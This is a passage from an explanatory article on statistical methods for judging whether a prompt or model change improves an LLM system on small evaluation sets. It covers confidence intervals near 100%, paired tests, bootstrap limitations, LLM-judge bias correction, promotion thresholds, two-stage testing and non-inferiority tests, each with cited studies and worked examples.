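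An average error of 2 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a team choosing between two prompts needs to know the difference between two scores. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and a system that is truly 2 points better will score lower 29% of the time. A prompt and its revision probably share some of their error, which would make these reversals less frequent. But the revision may fix a kind of failure that never distinguished the earlier models, and the subset may contain few examples of it. Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 prompt templates, with encouraging results, but they again measured the error in each score, not how often the method picks the better of two similar prompts.

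Wang's more basic objection is that when prediction noise is high, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, however carefully someone chooses them. Choosing them also becomes less reliable, because a model's past success on a question was partly luck. This is compatible with the MMLU finding, because the leaderboard that supplied those results scores the probabilities a model assigns to the options, which leaves little prediction noise. This kind of subset is much less suitable for testing an agent that solves a task on one run and fails it on the next.

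Agent benchmark scores vary by chance once systems solve some of the tasks some of the time, even if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Some people defend small benchmarks because of that difficulty, and Wang agrees in the extreme case, since nobody would ask for a larger sample if a model solved an important open problem. But until a model solves one, a benchmark of such problems gives no information, because every system scores zero. An hour-long task scored right or wrong adds only one result, so Wang suggests that smaller, harder benchmarks will need to extract more information from each attempt.

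### When more items stop helping

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that some benchmarks gain little from additional items after about the first 1,000, although the formula implies that precision keeps improving as a benchmark grows. They studied whether developers choosing training data can expect the dataset that produces the best small model to also produce the best large one. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. The higher this ratio, the more often the ranking of small models matched the ranking of larger ones.

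They then recalculated the ratio on random subsets of each benchmark. The ratio improved on every benchmark as the subsets grew to about 1,000 items, but on some it improved little after that. A set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model had more noise than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test.

This is consistent with the sample-size formula because Heineman and colleagues measured a different kind of noise, which is how much a model's score changes between saved versions during training. That fluctuation can persist however many questions there are. A team comparing two prompts on a fixed model has no training fluctuations, so adding independent items will keep reducing its error.

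The study's findings on item quality are more relevant to such a team. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios gave a better ratio than the full test, and the small models' rankings agreed with the larger models' rankings more often, by 2.6 percentage points. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. An item with a wrong answer key can still be discordant, in which case it adds noise and may cause a fix to be counted as a break. Repairing or removing such items can take less work than writing hundreds of new ones. Dropping whole subjects is riskier, because the average over the remaining subjects may no longer represent the requests the product receives.

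## Which intervals and tests hold up on a few dozen items?

Most of the intervals so far have assumed that chance errors follow a bell curve. With 50 items, that assumption causes more trouble when the score is close to 100%. For the incumbent's 35 out of 50, the usual 95% interval is 57% to 83%. Better methods give about 56% to 81%, which would hardly change a decision. But if a model gets all 50 right, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/50), or zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 49 out of 50, it runs from 94% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%.

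The formula is inaccurate because it uses the measured accuracy in place of the true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will get a perfect score on 36% of 50-item runs, and each of those runs gives a zero-width interval that misses the true accuracy. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time.

This matters more as models improve. In tests that the job-search company Indeed published in July 2026, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B answered 94% of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro correctly. A model that accurate would get a perfect score on 29% of 20-item pilots.

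### Intervals that work near 100%

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the measured one. It keeps every true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured accuracy m:

|m − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

When a model answers all N items correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from N/(N + 3.84) to 100%. For 50 items, the lower limit is 50/53.84, or 92.9%. For 49 correct out of 50, the interval is 89.5% to 99.6%.

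The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. It excludes a possible true accuracy only if a model with that accuracy would have less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the measured result, or less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low. A model with accuracy p gets all 50 items right with probability p⁵⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is 92.9%. The lower limit for a perfect score on 50 items is therefore 92.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

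Fifty items allow only 51 possible scores, so neither the Wilson nor the Clopper-Pearson 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage at every accuracy. When the true accuracy is 98%, the Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are wider than necessary for most accuracies.

### The Bayesian alternative

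In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated benchmarks. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, then simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% at every size.

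The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true accuracy p is before the run. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible. If S of N answers are right, the probability of those results is proportional to

p^S × (1 − p)^(N − S)

Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling the total to 1 gives the posterior, which is a standard distribution:

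p ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. For 35 out of 50, the posterior is Beta(36, 16) and the interval is 56% to 81%. For 50 out of 50, the posterior is Beta(51, 1), and the probability that the true accuracy is below p is p⁵¹. Setting that to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 93.0%. Statistical software can compute these percentiles in one line of code. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in the interval. People often misinterpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

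The posteriors also give a probability that one system is better. For the invented pilot, if we draw the incumbent's accuracy from Beta(36, 16) and the candidate's from Beta(40, 12), the candidate is ahead in about 81% of draws. This calculation ignores the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues account for it by drawing 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weighting each by how well it predicts the four counts in the paired table.

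The 81% depends on the uniform prior, which treats differences of 30 or 40 points between two prompts as plausible. If true gains have the 3-point spread assumed earlier, the probability falls to about 71%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because a more specific one is hard to justify and could bias the result. That is reasonable for a published score, but a team with records of its past changes can use them to justify a more specific prior.

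The main simulation also favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation draws true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small sets but generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation. They agree that this approximation works on thousands of items but deliberately set no exact size at which it becomes safe.

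### The exact test for a paired comparison

The coin-toss calculation used for the invented pilot is the exact form of McNemar's test, which can test a gain without assuming a normal distribution. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Nine or more fixes occur in 11 of them (10 + 1), and nine or more breaks in another 11, so the p-value for 9 fixes against 1 break is 22/1,024, or 0.021. For 8 against 2, it is 2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.109.

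The normal approximation gets the second case wrong. Eight fixes and two breaks on 50 items give a gain of 12 percentage points with a standard error of 6.1, so the 95% interval just excludes zero and the gain looks significant.

With five discordant items, even a 5–0 split is not significant (p = 0.063). *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares automatic and human judges on sets of at most eight clips. Seven of 48 differences were significant using intervals that ignored the pairing, but only two passed the exact test, both with 8–0 splits.

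The test works with a single run per item, even if the model's answers are random. *Instability Floors* (2026), which covers fairness audits of clinical AI agents, explains why. If both conditions have the same solve rate on an item, a disagreement on that item is equally likely to go either way. But the test can miss real changes that cancel out, because a prompt that helps on some items and hurts equally on others will produce about as many fixes as breaks.

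Sayani, Karwande and Bharadwaj (2026) report a typical small result in *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models*. They asked a model 120 questions about 30 invented patients, with and without a structured summary of each patient's history. The summary raised accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3% by correcting five answers and making one wrong. If each of those six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 14/64, so p is 0.219. They call the result encouraging but not conclusive, and note that the 120 results aren't fully independent because each patient supplied four questions.

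### An interval for the gain

Sayani and colleagues give no interval for the gain itself. The Bonett-Price interval works on small paired sets, and it is almost as simple as the usual one. It adds one imaginary fix and one imaginary break to the table:

f = (fixes + 1)/(N + 2), b = (breaks + 1)/(N + 2)

interval = f − b ± 1.96 × √( (f + b − (f − b)²) / (N + 2) )

For the clinical questions, this gives about −1 to +8 points. For the invented pilot it gives −5 to +21, slightly wider than the earlier −4 to +20. The two intervals differ more when a light revision leaves the results on all 50 items unchanged. The usual interval is then exactly zero, while the Bonett-Price interval is −5 to +5 points.

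Arawjo (2026) recommends this interval in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after comparing many methods on sets of 15 to 100 items. The table shows how often several supposed 95% intervals contained the true value in simulations with items scored right or wrong. The percentile bootstrap, a popular method, resamples the results many times and bases its interval on the spread of the recalculated scores.

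| Items | One score: normal | One score: bootstrap | One score: Wilson | Paired gain: bootstrap | Paired gain: Bonett-Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% | 63% | 99% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 89% | 97% |

These averages include deliberately hard cases, such as true accuracies of 2% and 98%. Bowyer and colleagues' paired method did nearly as well as Bonett-Price, with coverage of 96% to 99%. Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price partly because its worst case was better, at 92% compared with 89%.

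For p-values on right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends mid-p, a variant of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the observed split. The exact test is cautious. With ten discordant items, a result is significant only if the split is at least 9 against 1, so the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 5%. In the simulations, mid-p raised average power from 28% to 33%. Its false-positive rate averaged 2% but reached 8% in the worst case. A split of 8 against 2 is still not significant under mid-p (p = 0.065), but a split of 7 against 1 is significant under mid-p (p = 0.039) and not under the exact test (p = 0.070). Because the two tests can disagree, a team should choose between them before it sees the results.

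Graded scores are easier to handle. For paired scores on a continuous scale, the ordinary t interval, which is slightly wider than the normal interval to allow for a small sample, had 95% coverage at every sample size. Arawjo recommends a version of it that stays within the ends of the scale, and a Bayesian interval for 1-to-5 ratings. For p-values on both kinds of score, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the item differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences.

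### What these methods say about 20 items

Arawjo also tested eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then drew random sets of 20 to simulate pilots. Choosing the prompt with the highest score picked a worse one 43% of the time. With Bonett-Price intervals, widened to allow for the 28 possible pairs, pilots ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80. The 97% figure is probably too optimistic for new tickets, because each 80-ticket draw contained two-thirds of the tickets used to judge whether its conclusion was right.

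Arawjo's evalstats package does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. This limit is partly a convention, based loosely on the simulations. The exact test is still valid with fewer than 15 items, as the 8-against-0 splits show, but it can detect only very large differences.

AI companies often plot one standard error on either side of a score, as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. These error bars often look more precise than the intervals above, but even on a large benchmark they contain the true value only about 68% of the time.

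### The dispute over the bootstrap

To bootstrap a 50-item pilot, a team draws 50 items from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The team repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. The method needs no formula, so it works for almost any metric. But it can only redraw results that the pilot contains. If the model got all 50 items right, every redrawn set also scores 100%, and the interval has zero width. If a comparison has four fixes and no breaks, the candidate can't lose in any redrawn set.

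Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, while the company Indeed recommends the bootstrap for teams that want to use only one method. Indeed simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%. With one run per item, the bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time for 100 items, 96.0% for 200 and 95.2% for 400. With five runs per item, redrawing items together with all their runs gave coverage of 94.8% to 95.8%.

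Indeed's results mostly don't contradict Arawjo's, because its tests included no set below 100 items and no accuracy near 0 or 100%, where the bootstrap does worst. The normal approximation did just as well as the bootstrap in Indeed's simulation, so the choice between them hardly matters for plain accuracy at these sizes. The bootstrap also fell less short on Arawjo's real benchmark data than on the synthetic data. For paired right-or-wrong items, the percentile bootstrap had 83% coverage with 15 items, 94% with 50 and 96% with 100.

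The advice conflicts for right-or-wrong items in sets below 100, and probably for somewhat larger sets when scores are near the ceiling. The evidence favours the Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals in these cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the normal and percentile bootstrap intervals did worst for single proportions. A bootstrap that adds a few imaginary results before resampling maintained its coverage. The conflict is small for graded scores, because the ordinary bootstrap's coverage on paired continuous scores was 92% with 15 items and 94% with 50.

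The BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skewness, had worse coverage than the percentile bootstrap at every sample size in Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong items. With 15 items, its intervals contained the true value 55% of the time, against 63% for the percentile version. Some advice recommends BCa, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation framework, describes its coverage as better than the percentile version's. On 100 to 400 items, Indeed found a small benefit for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, but warns that the correction is least reliable on small, skewed samples.

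The bootstrap is most useful for metrics that have no simple formula and for items that share a source. Wilson intervals and McNemar's test both assume independent items. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) calculated Wilson intervals for repeated trials that shared prompts and games, then bootstrapped whole groups of related trials. The bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide. With only a few groups, though, the bootstrap has too little data to resample. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage on small sets.

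### Scores from an LLM judge

None of these methods corrects a biased grader. Teams often check how well an LLM judge agrees with people, then test its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, this produced many false positives. For 1-to-5 ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which is usually described as almost perfect. For right-or-wrong grades, the false-positive rate could still be about 37% with a kappa of 0.81.

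High agreement can make the problem worse because it often means the judge's random errors are small. If the judge also slightly favors longer answers, that bias can then produce a significant test result that is mistaken for a real difference between the systems.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small sample of human grades. People grade a random subset of the items for both systems, and the difference between their grades and the judge's gives an estimate of the judge's bias:

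corrected gain = λ × (judge's average gain on all items) + average over human-graded items of (human gain − λ × judge's gain)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the judge predicts human grades well and close to 0 when it doesn't. The interval for the corrected gain also includes the uncertainty from having only a few human grades.

In one example with simulated data, Arawjo compared two versions of a feedback-writing tool on 60 transcripts. The new version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it wrote shorter answers and the judge preferred long ones. The judge's scores showed a change of −0.08 points. Correcting them with human grades for 15 of the transcripts gave a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

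A second example used 860 real student essays on four topics. The average score from six LLM judges differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the LLM scores with 30 human-graded essays per topic raised p to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random choices of essays, and 3.7% of the repeats led to a false finding.

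The correction makes a small human sample worth more, by an amount that depends on how well the judge tracks it. If n of N items have human grades and r is the correlation between the judge and the humans, the sample is worth about

n / ( 1 − r²(1 − n/N) )

human grades. With r² = 0.4, 30 human grades out of 300 items are worth about 47. On a 50-item pilot, the same 30 grades are worth only about 36, so grading the other 20 items by hand is better. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system and an r² of at least 0.4. The human-graded items must be a random sample, and nobody may have used them to tune the judge.

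### Choosing a method

The table assumes independent items except where it says otherwise.

| Data | Under about 100 items | Several hundred items or more |
|---|---|---|
| One score, right or wrong | Wilson or Beta posterior | The same; the normal interval also works away from 0% and 100% |
| Paired gain, right or wrong | Bonett-Price interval; exact or mid-p McNemar test | The same; the normal paired interval also works if there are many discordant items |
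| Paired gain, graded scores | t interval; Wilcoxon signed-rank test | t interval or bootstrap |
| Metrics with no simple formula | A Bayesian model if one exists; treat a bootstrap interval as too narrow | Bootstrap |
| Items that share sources | A Bayesian model of the clusters, or items from more sources | Clustered standard error or bootstrap of whole clusters, if there are many clusters |
| LLM-judge scores | Human grades for every item | Judge scores corrected with at least 30 random human grades per system |

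## What should a single change have to show before promotion?

Intervals and p-values describe how uncertain a measured gain is, but they don't determine whether to promote the candidate. In the invented pilot, the candidate scored 8 points higher than the incumbent on 50 items. One engineer might promote it because it scored higher, and another because it beat a 5-point minimum. A third might refuse because the gain isn't significant, and a fourth might want to test it again on fresh items. Each is applying a different acceptance rule, the stated condition under which a candidate replaces the incumbent. The best rule for the team depends on how good its proposals usually are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, neither of which the pilot measures.

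### The expected-value threshold

Suppose the team wants the highest accuracy on average, and switching prompts costs nothing. It should then promote a candidate whenever the expected true gain is above zero. The shrinkage formula gives that expectation from the average true gain of the team's proposals (μ), their spread (τ) and the standard error. Setting the expectation to zero and solving for the measured gain gives the bar:

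promote if measured gain > −μ × SE² / τ²

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, prove that no other cut-off does better on average if true gains and chance errors both follow bell curves. (An A/B test shows two versions of a website or product to randomly chosen groups of users. Most research on these rules comes from companies that run thousands of such tests.)

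If proposals are neutral on average, μ is zero, so the bar is zero no matter how many items the team runs. If proposals lose 2 points on average with a spread of 3, the bar is 2 × 40/9, or about 9 points, on 50 items and 2 × 4/9, or about 0.9 points, on 500. The bar is lower on the larger run because its result needs less correction for luck. The invented pilot gained 8 points, just short of the 50-item bar.

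An average loss is plausible because most edits to a well-tuned prompt could easily do slight harm. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) studied tests at Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, and they consider an average effect of zero or below realistic for mature products, where teams have already made the easy improvements. The 2-point loss here is only an illustration, and a team would have to estimate its own average from past changes.

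### Comparing the rules

The table applies four rules to one candidate from a team whose proposals lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a spread of 3 points. The expected change is the average effect on true accuracy, counted as zero when the team keeps the incumbent.

| Rule | Chance of promotion, 50 items | Expected change, 50 items | Chance of promotion, 500 items | Expected change, 500 items |
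|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 39% | −0.28 points | 29% | +0.27 points |
| Gain of at least 5 points | 16% | −0.01 points | 3% | +0.10 points |
| Significant at the 5% level | 2% | +0.02 points | 5% | +0.16 points |
| Positive expected value | 6% | +0.03 points | 21% | +0.30 points |

A team that knew every true gain would average +0.45 points. A 50-item pilot provides too little information for any promotion rule to get close to that.

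If proposals are neutral on average, promoting on any measured gain is the same as the expected-value rule, and it adds about 0.5 points per candidate even with only 50 items. It does harm when most proposals are bad, because a small pilot then lets many of them through.

A fixed minimum gain is easy to agree on in advance and can allow for drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure, but no single number suits every run. In the table, 5 points is too low for 50 items and too high for 500.

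A team can apply a significance test without knowing anything about past proposals. A change with no true effect passes about 2.5% of the time, no matter who proposed it or how optimistic they were. That protection is useful when a team has no records of past proposals or doesn't trust the records it has.

The expected-value rule performs best in the table because it uses the correct average and spread. If the team believes its proposals lose 2 points on average but the true average is zero, it misses more than half of the available gain by using its 9-point bar on 50 items.

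### Why 5% has no special claim

Any promotion threshold based on expected value is equivalent to some p-value cut-off. With the numbers above, the equivalent one-sided cut-off (counting gains but not losses) is 8% on 50 items and 33% on 500. The usual two-sided 5% test requires a one-sided p-value below 2.5%. That cut-off would be best on 500 items only if the team's proposals lost almost 9 points on average, in which case the team should probably stop testing them.

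For eBay's tests from 2016, Goldberg and Johndrow estimated that the best cut-off was a one-sided p-value of about 0.45, instead of the usual 0.05. Sudijono and colleagues also found a cut-off closer to 0.5 than to 0.05 for a Netflix programme. In their simulations, requiring p < 0.05 could lose nearly 80% of the achievable returns, depending on the number of ideas and users.

Both results come from tests with very large numbers of users and a slightly negative average effect, so the figures don't apply to a 50-item pilot, but the reasoning does. The 5% level is a convention about how often to raise a false alarm, and it ignores how much harm a false alarm or a missed gain would do.

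Goldberg and Johndrow suggest one reason why a cut-off of 0.05 might still work tolerably well. Teams often modify a failed feature and test it again, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. Dividing a cut-off of 0.45 by nine attempts gives 0.05, and 99% of the features at eBay had nine tests or fewer. They call their own analysis unsatisfactory, but it does suggest that a strict cut-off can compensate for uncounted retries.

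### What the two mistakes cost

A missed gain costs the team that gain for as long as it keeps the old prompt. A wrong promotion costs accuracy, and even a harmless one takes work to deploy and maintain. If switching costs as much as s points of accuracy are worth, the expected true gain has to exceed s, and the bar becomes

promote if measured gain > s + (s − μ) × SE² / τ²

If the burden of switching offsets 1 point of gain, the measured gain required for promotion rises from 9 to about 14 points on 50 items, but only from 0.9 to 2.3 on 500. The increase is larger in a small pilot because most of its measured gain is luck.

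Losses may also hurt more than equal gains help, for example when customers have built their own systems around the product's current behaviour. If a lost point counts three times as much as a gained one, the bar is about 15 points on 50 items and 1.9 on 500. If instead the team can detect bad promotions and roll them back soon enough to cut every loss to a third, the bar falls to about 2.4 points on 50 items and slightly below zero on 500. But a team can undo only the losses it notices, and a 2-point drop is easy to miss when nobody grades the product's answers.

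Sudijono and colleagues also asked what would justify a threshold of p < 0.05 at Netflix. Either each change would have to require about a year's work by several engineers, which they consider realistic for some ideas, or the company would have to weight losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

A wrong promotion can also end the search for a better change. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimated the resulting loss by assuming that experimenters stop looking once they think they have a winner. The expected loss from a false discovery was 1.95% of the metric, larger than about three-quarters of the improvements measured in the paper's data. The loss should be smaller for a team that keeps testing prompts after each promotion.

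### A few very large winners

The bars above assume that true gains follow a bell curve, which makes very large gains almost impossible. If the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme gains are much more common than a bell curve implies, it can be better to test many ideas on few items each. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "lean" strategy. Small tests can find the extreme winners, which account for most of the total value when the tails are very fat. With thinner tails, a few large tests do better, because a small test rarely changes the decision.

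*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018, preliminary version) studied about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing. It found that the distribution of effects had extremely fat tails and concluded that the average experiment was larger than it needed to be. Netflix's data supported a similar recommendation even with a bell curve, if tests cost little or nothing to run.

To see how this could apply to prompts, suppose one proposal in 50 fixes a serious fault and gains 20 points, while the rest lose 2 points on average with a spread of 3. A team pilots 1,000 proposals on 50 items each and follows up every gain above 12 points. It will catch about 18 of the 20 large winners, along with about 22 ordinary changes that scored well by luck. Testing those 40 on 500 fresh items each brings the total to 70,000 runs per system. The same number of runs would have covered only 140 proposals at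 500 items each, with about three large winners among them.

Accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points, so a benchmark can't have the unlimited tails the theory describes. The example works because the winners are so far ahead of everything else. Once a product has no serious faults left to fix, the case for many tiny pilots is much weaker.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that when effects have fat tails, small measured gains, even barely significant ones, need heavy shrinkage, while extreme gains need very little. With tails like Bing's, if any expected gain after shrinkage justified switching, the best threshold for a measured gain was 0.47 standard errors. If the expected gain had to exceed 0.01%, the threshold rose to 2.39 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual significance test. If it had to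 exceed 0.05%, the threshold rose only to 3.61.

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false positives, mainly because about 70% of all the effects tested were truly zero.

Small pilots would make a significant result more likely to be false. If 70% of a team's prompt changes did nothing and the rest had true effects of 5 points, a 50-item pilot would detect only about 12% of the real effects. About half of the significant results from such pilots would be false.

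The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because a change with no effect does no direct harm. A team can tolerate many false discoveries for the sake of a few large winners if promotion has no drawbacks and the search continues, but not if every promotion adds complexity or ends the search. Berman and Van den Bulte recommend considering two-stage tests, which suit either case because the small first stage is only used to choose which changes deserve a larger test.

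### Pilot, then confirm

In a two-stage test, the team chooses candidates on one set of items and measures them on another. For example, it might run each candidate on 50 items, run those with a gain on 500 fresh items, and promote the ones that gain again. If candidates lose 2 points on average, this test adds 0.23 points per candidate and uses an average of 244 items on each. Running every candidate on 500 items and promoting any gain adds 0.27 points, so the two-stage test keeps most of the benefit with about half the items.

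The team should then report only the gain from the fresh items. In this example, the promoted candidates have an average gain of 5.7 points in the pilot and 2.5 points in the confirmation run, but their true gain averages 1.4 points. Even the confirmation figure is too high because the team promotes only candidates that also did well in that run. Averaging the confirmation gains of all candidates that reached that run, including those that failed it, removes this bias, so a team that wants accurate records of its progress has to keep the failures in them.

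*Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes the same procedure at Microsoft, where the first stage typically compared two to five candidates, and sometimes ten. Teams usually analysed only the second stage. Deng and colleagues argue that this wastes data, and developed ways to combine both stages while correcting for the selection.

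For the decision itself, Goldberg and Johndrow's formula can include the pilot. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the pilot and the confirmation run, the bar for the confirmation run is

−μ × SE₂² / τ² − (SE₂² / SE₁²) × pilot gain

A pilot gain of 8 points lowers the bar on 500 fresh items from 0.9 points to 0.1. The invented candidate still fails because it lost 0.8 points on its fresh items. The pilot moves the bar so little because it has only a tenth as many items, and a team loses very little by ignoring it at this stage.

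Multiplying the p-values from the two stages overstates the evidence. If both stages give p = 0.2, the product is 0.04, which looks significant. But the product of two p-values is small more often than a single p-value is, and the correct combined value, by the formula that Deng and colleagues give, is 0.17. If the pilot chose the best of several candidates, its p-value needs correcting for that selection before the two are combined.

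Microsoft could use many of the same people in both stages because the effect of a change usually varies little between users compared with the other noise. The effect can vary more between benchmark items, since a new prompt may reliably fix one item and break another. If data noise makes up a quarter of the variance of the gain, as in the earlier example, two runs on the same items share a quarter of their error variance, so part of the luck that got the candidate through its pilot would carry over to the confirmation run.

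A second set of items can also show that a gain is narrower than it looked. The software company Verint had to replace the model behind a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that an automatic prompt optimiser raised estimated correctness by 8.0 points on a small internal test set (90% interval 3.0 to 13.7). On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, the same prompt lowered estimated correctness by 0.5 points (interval −4.0 to +3.1). The HotpotQA questions are of a different kind, so the internal gain may be real, but Casey and colleagues wanted a prompt that works better across many contexts and had no evidence that this one did.

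### When the candidate only has to be no worse

Many changes aren't meant to improve accuracy. A team may want a cheaper or faster model, or its supplier may be retiring the old one. The team then has to show that the candidate isn't much worse, which needs a different test from showing that it's better.

A non-inferiority test starts from a margin M, the largest loss the team will tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least M, and the team rejects it if

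measured gain − 1.645 × SE > −M

The left side is the lower end of a 90% interval, so a candidate that really is M points worse passes only 5% of the time. Suppose the two systems tie on 50 items with 20% discordance. The lower end is −1.645 × 6.3, so the tie rules out only losses above about 10 points. The number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the systems are truly equal, is

N = ( (1.645 + 0.84) × σ / M )²

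With 20% discordance and a 3-point margin, the comparison needs about 1,370 items. If the candidate is actually 1 point worse, a loss the team would accept, it needs about 3,090, because the true loss is then only 2 points from the margin.

Teams often skip this test and treat "no significant difference" as proof that two systems are equal. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a medical review, points out that a smaller trial is more likely to find no significant difference, even though having fewer patients doesn't make the treatments more alike.

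Researchers have long treated a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, 67% of which based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless".

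*Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 413 legal research questions, shows that a non-significant difference does not rule out a sizeable loss. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave different results on 91 questions, a discordance of 22%, with Claude ahead on 52 and GPT-5.5 on 39. The p-value is 0.17, but the 90% interval for switching from Claude to GPT-5.5 runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 0.6, so the switch would fail even a 5-point margin. Discordance among the twelve neighbouring pairs on this leaderboard ranged from 12% to 27%, which also supports 20% as a default for planning.

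*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) gives an example of a test that passed. Quantized models store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. Patodiya compared a lightly quantized 3B-parameter model with a heavily quantized 7B one on 542 programming tasks. The 3B model solved 366, including 48 that the 7B model missed, and the 7B model solved 363, including 45 that the 3B model missed.

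The 90% interval for the smaller model's gain was −2.4 to +3.5 points. With a 3-point margin, the smaller model is non-inferior, and it used about half as much energy per solved task. This doesn't show that the two models are equivalent. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that equivalence requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides, and this one extends to +3.5.

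Patodiya acknowledges choosing the margin after seeing the data, and a 2-point margin would have reversed the verdict. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin in advance and basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, instead of a round number. The margin can be based on what the saving is worth. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test for replacing one of several human annotators with an LLM, allows a small loss of reliability because LLM annotations are much cheaper.

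Verint's model replacement shows how the choice of test affects the result. The company wanted to change models without degrading performance, but Casey and colleagues dropped every model whose 90% interval included a loss, which in effect required evidence of an improvement. Gemma 3 27B had estimated gains of 0.6 points on the internal set and 3.4 on HotpotQA, but they dropped it because the lower ends of its intervals were −4.8 and −0.7. It would have passed a 5-point margin on both sets and failed a 3-point margin on the internal one. The strict rule did Verint little harm because several other models passed it, but a team with only one affordable replacement might have rejected an adequate model.

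The expected-value rule and a non-inferiority test can also lead to different decisions. Suppose the money saved by using a cheaper model is worth 2 points of accuracy, and such models lose 2 points on average, with a spread of 3. After a tie on 50 items, the expected loss is about 1.6 points, which is less than the savings are worth, so switching is worthwhile on average. But the model would fail the non-inferiority test at any margin below 10 points. A team that can easily switch back may reasonably use the expected-value rule, while one that has promised its customers a certain quality needs the non-inferiority test.

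### Gains and losses inside an average

A candidate can pass any of these tests and still break many items that used to work. Some of the fixes and breaks in a single run are only prediction noise, so repeated runs are needed to identify which items really changed.

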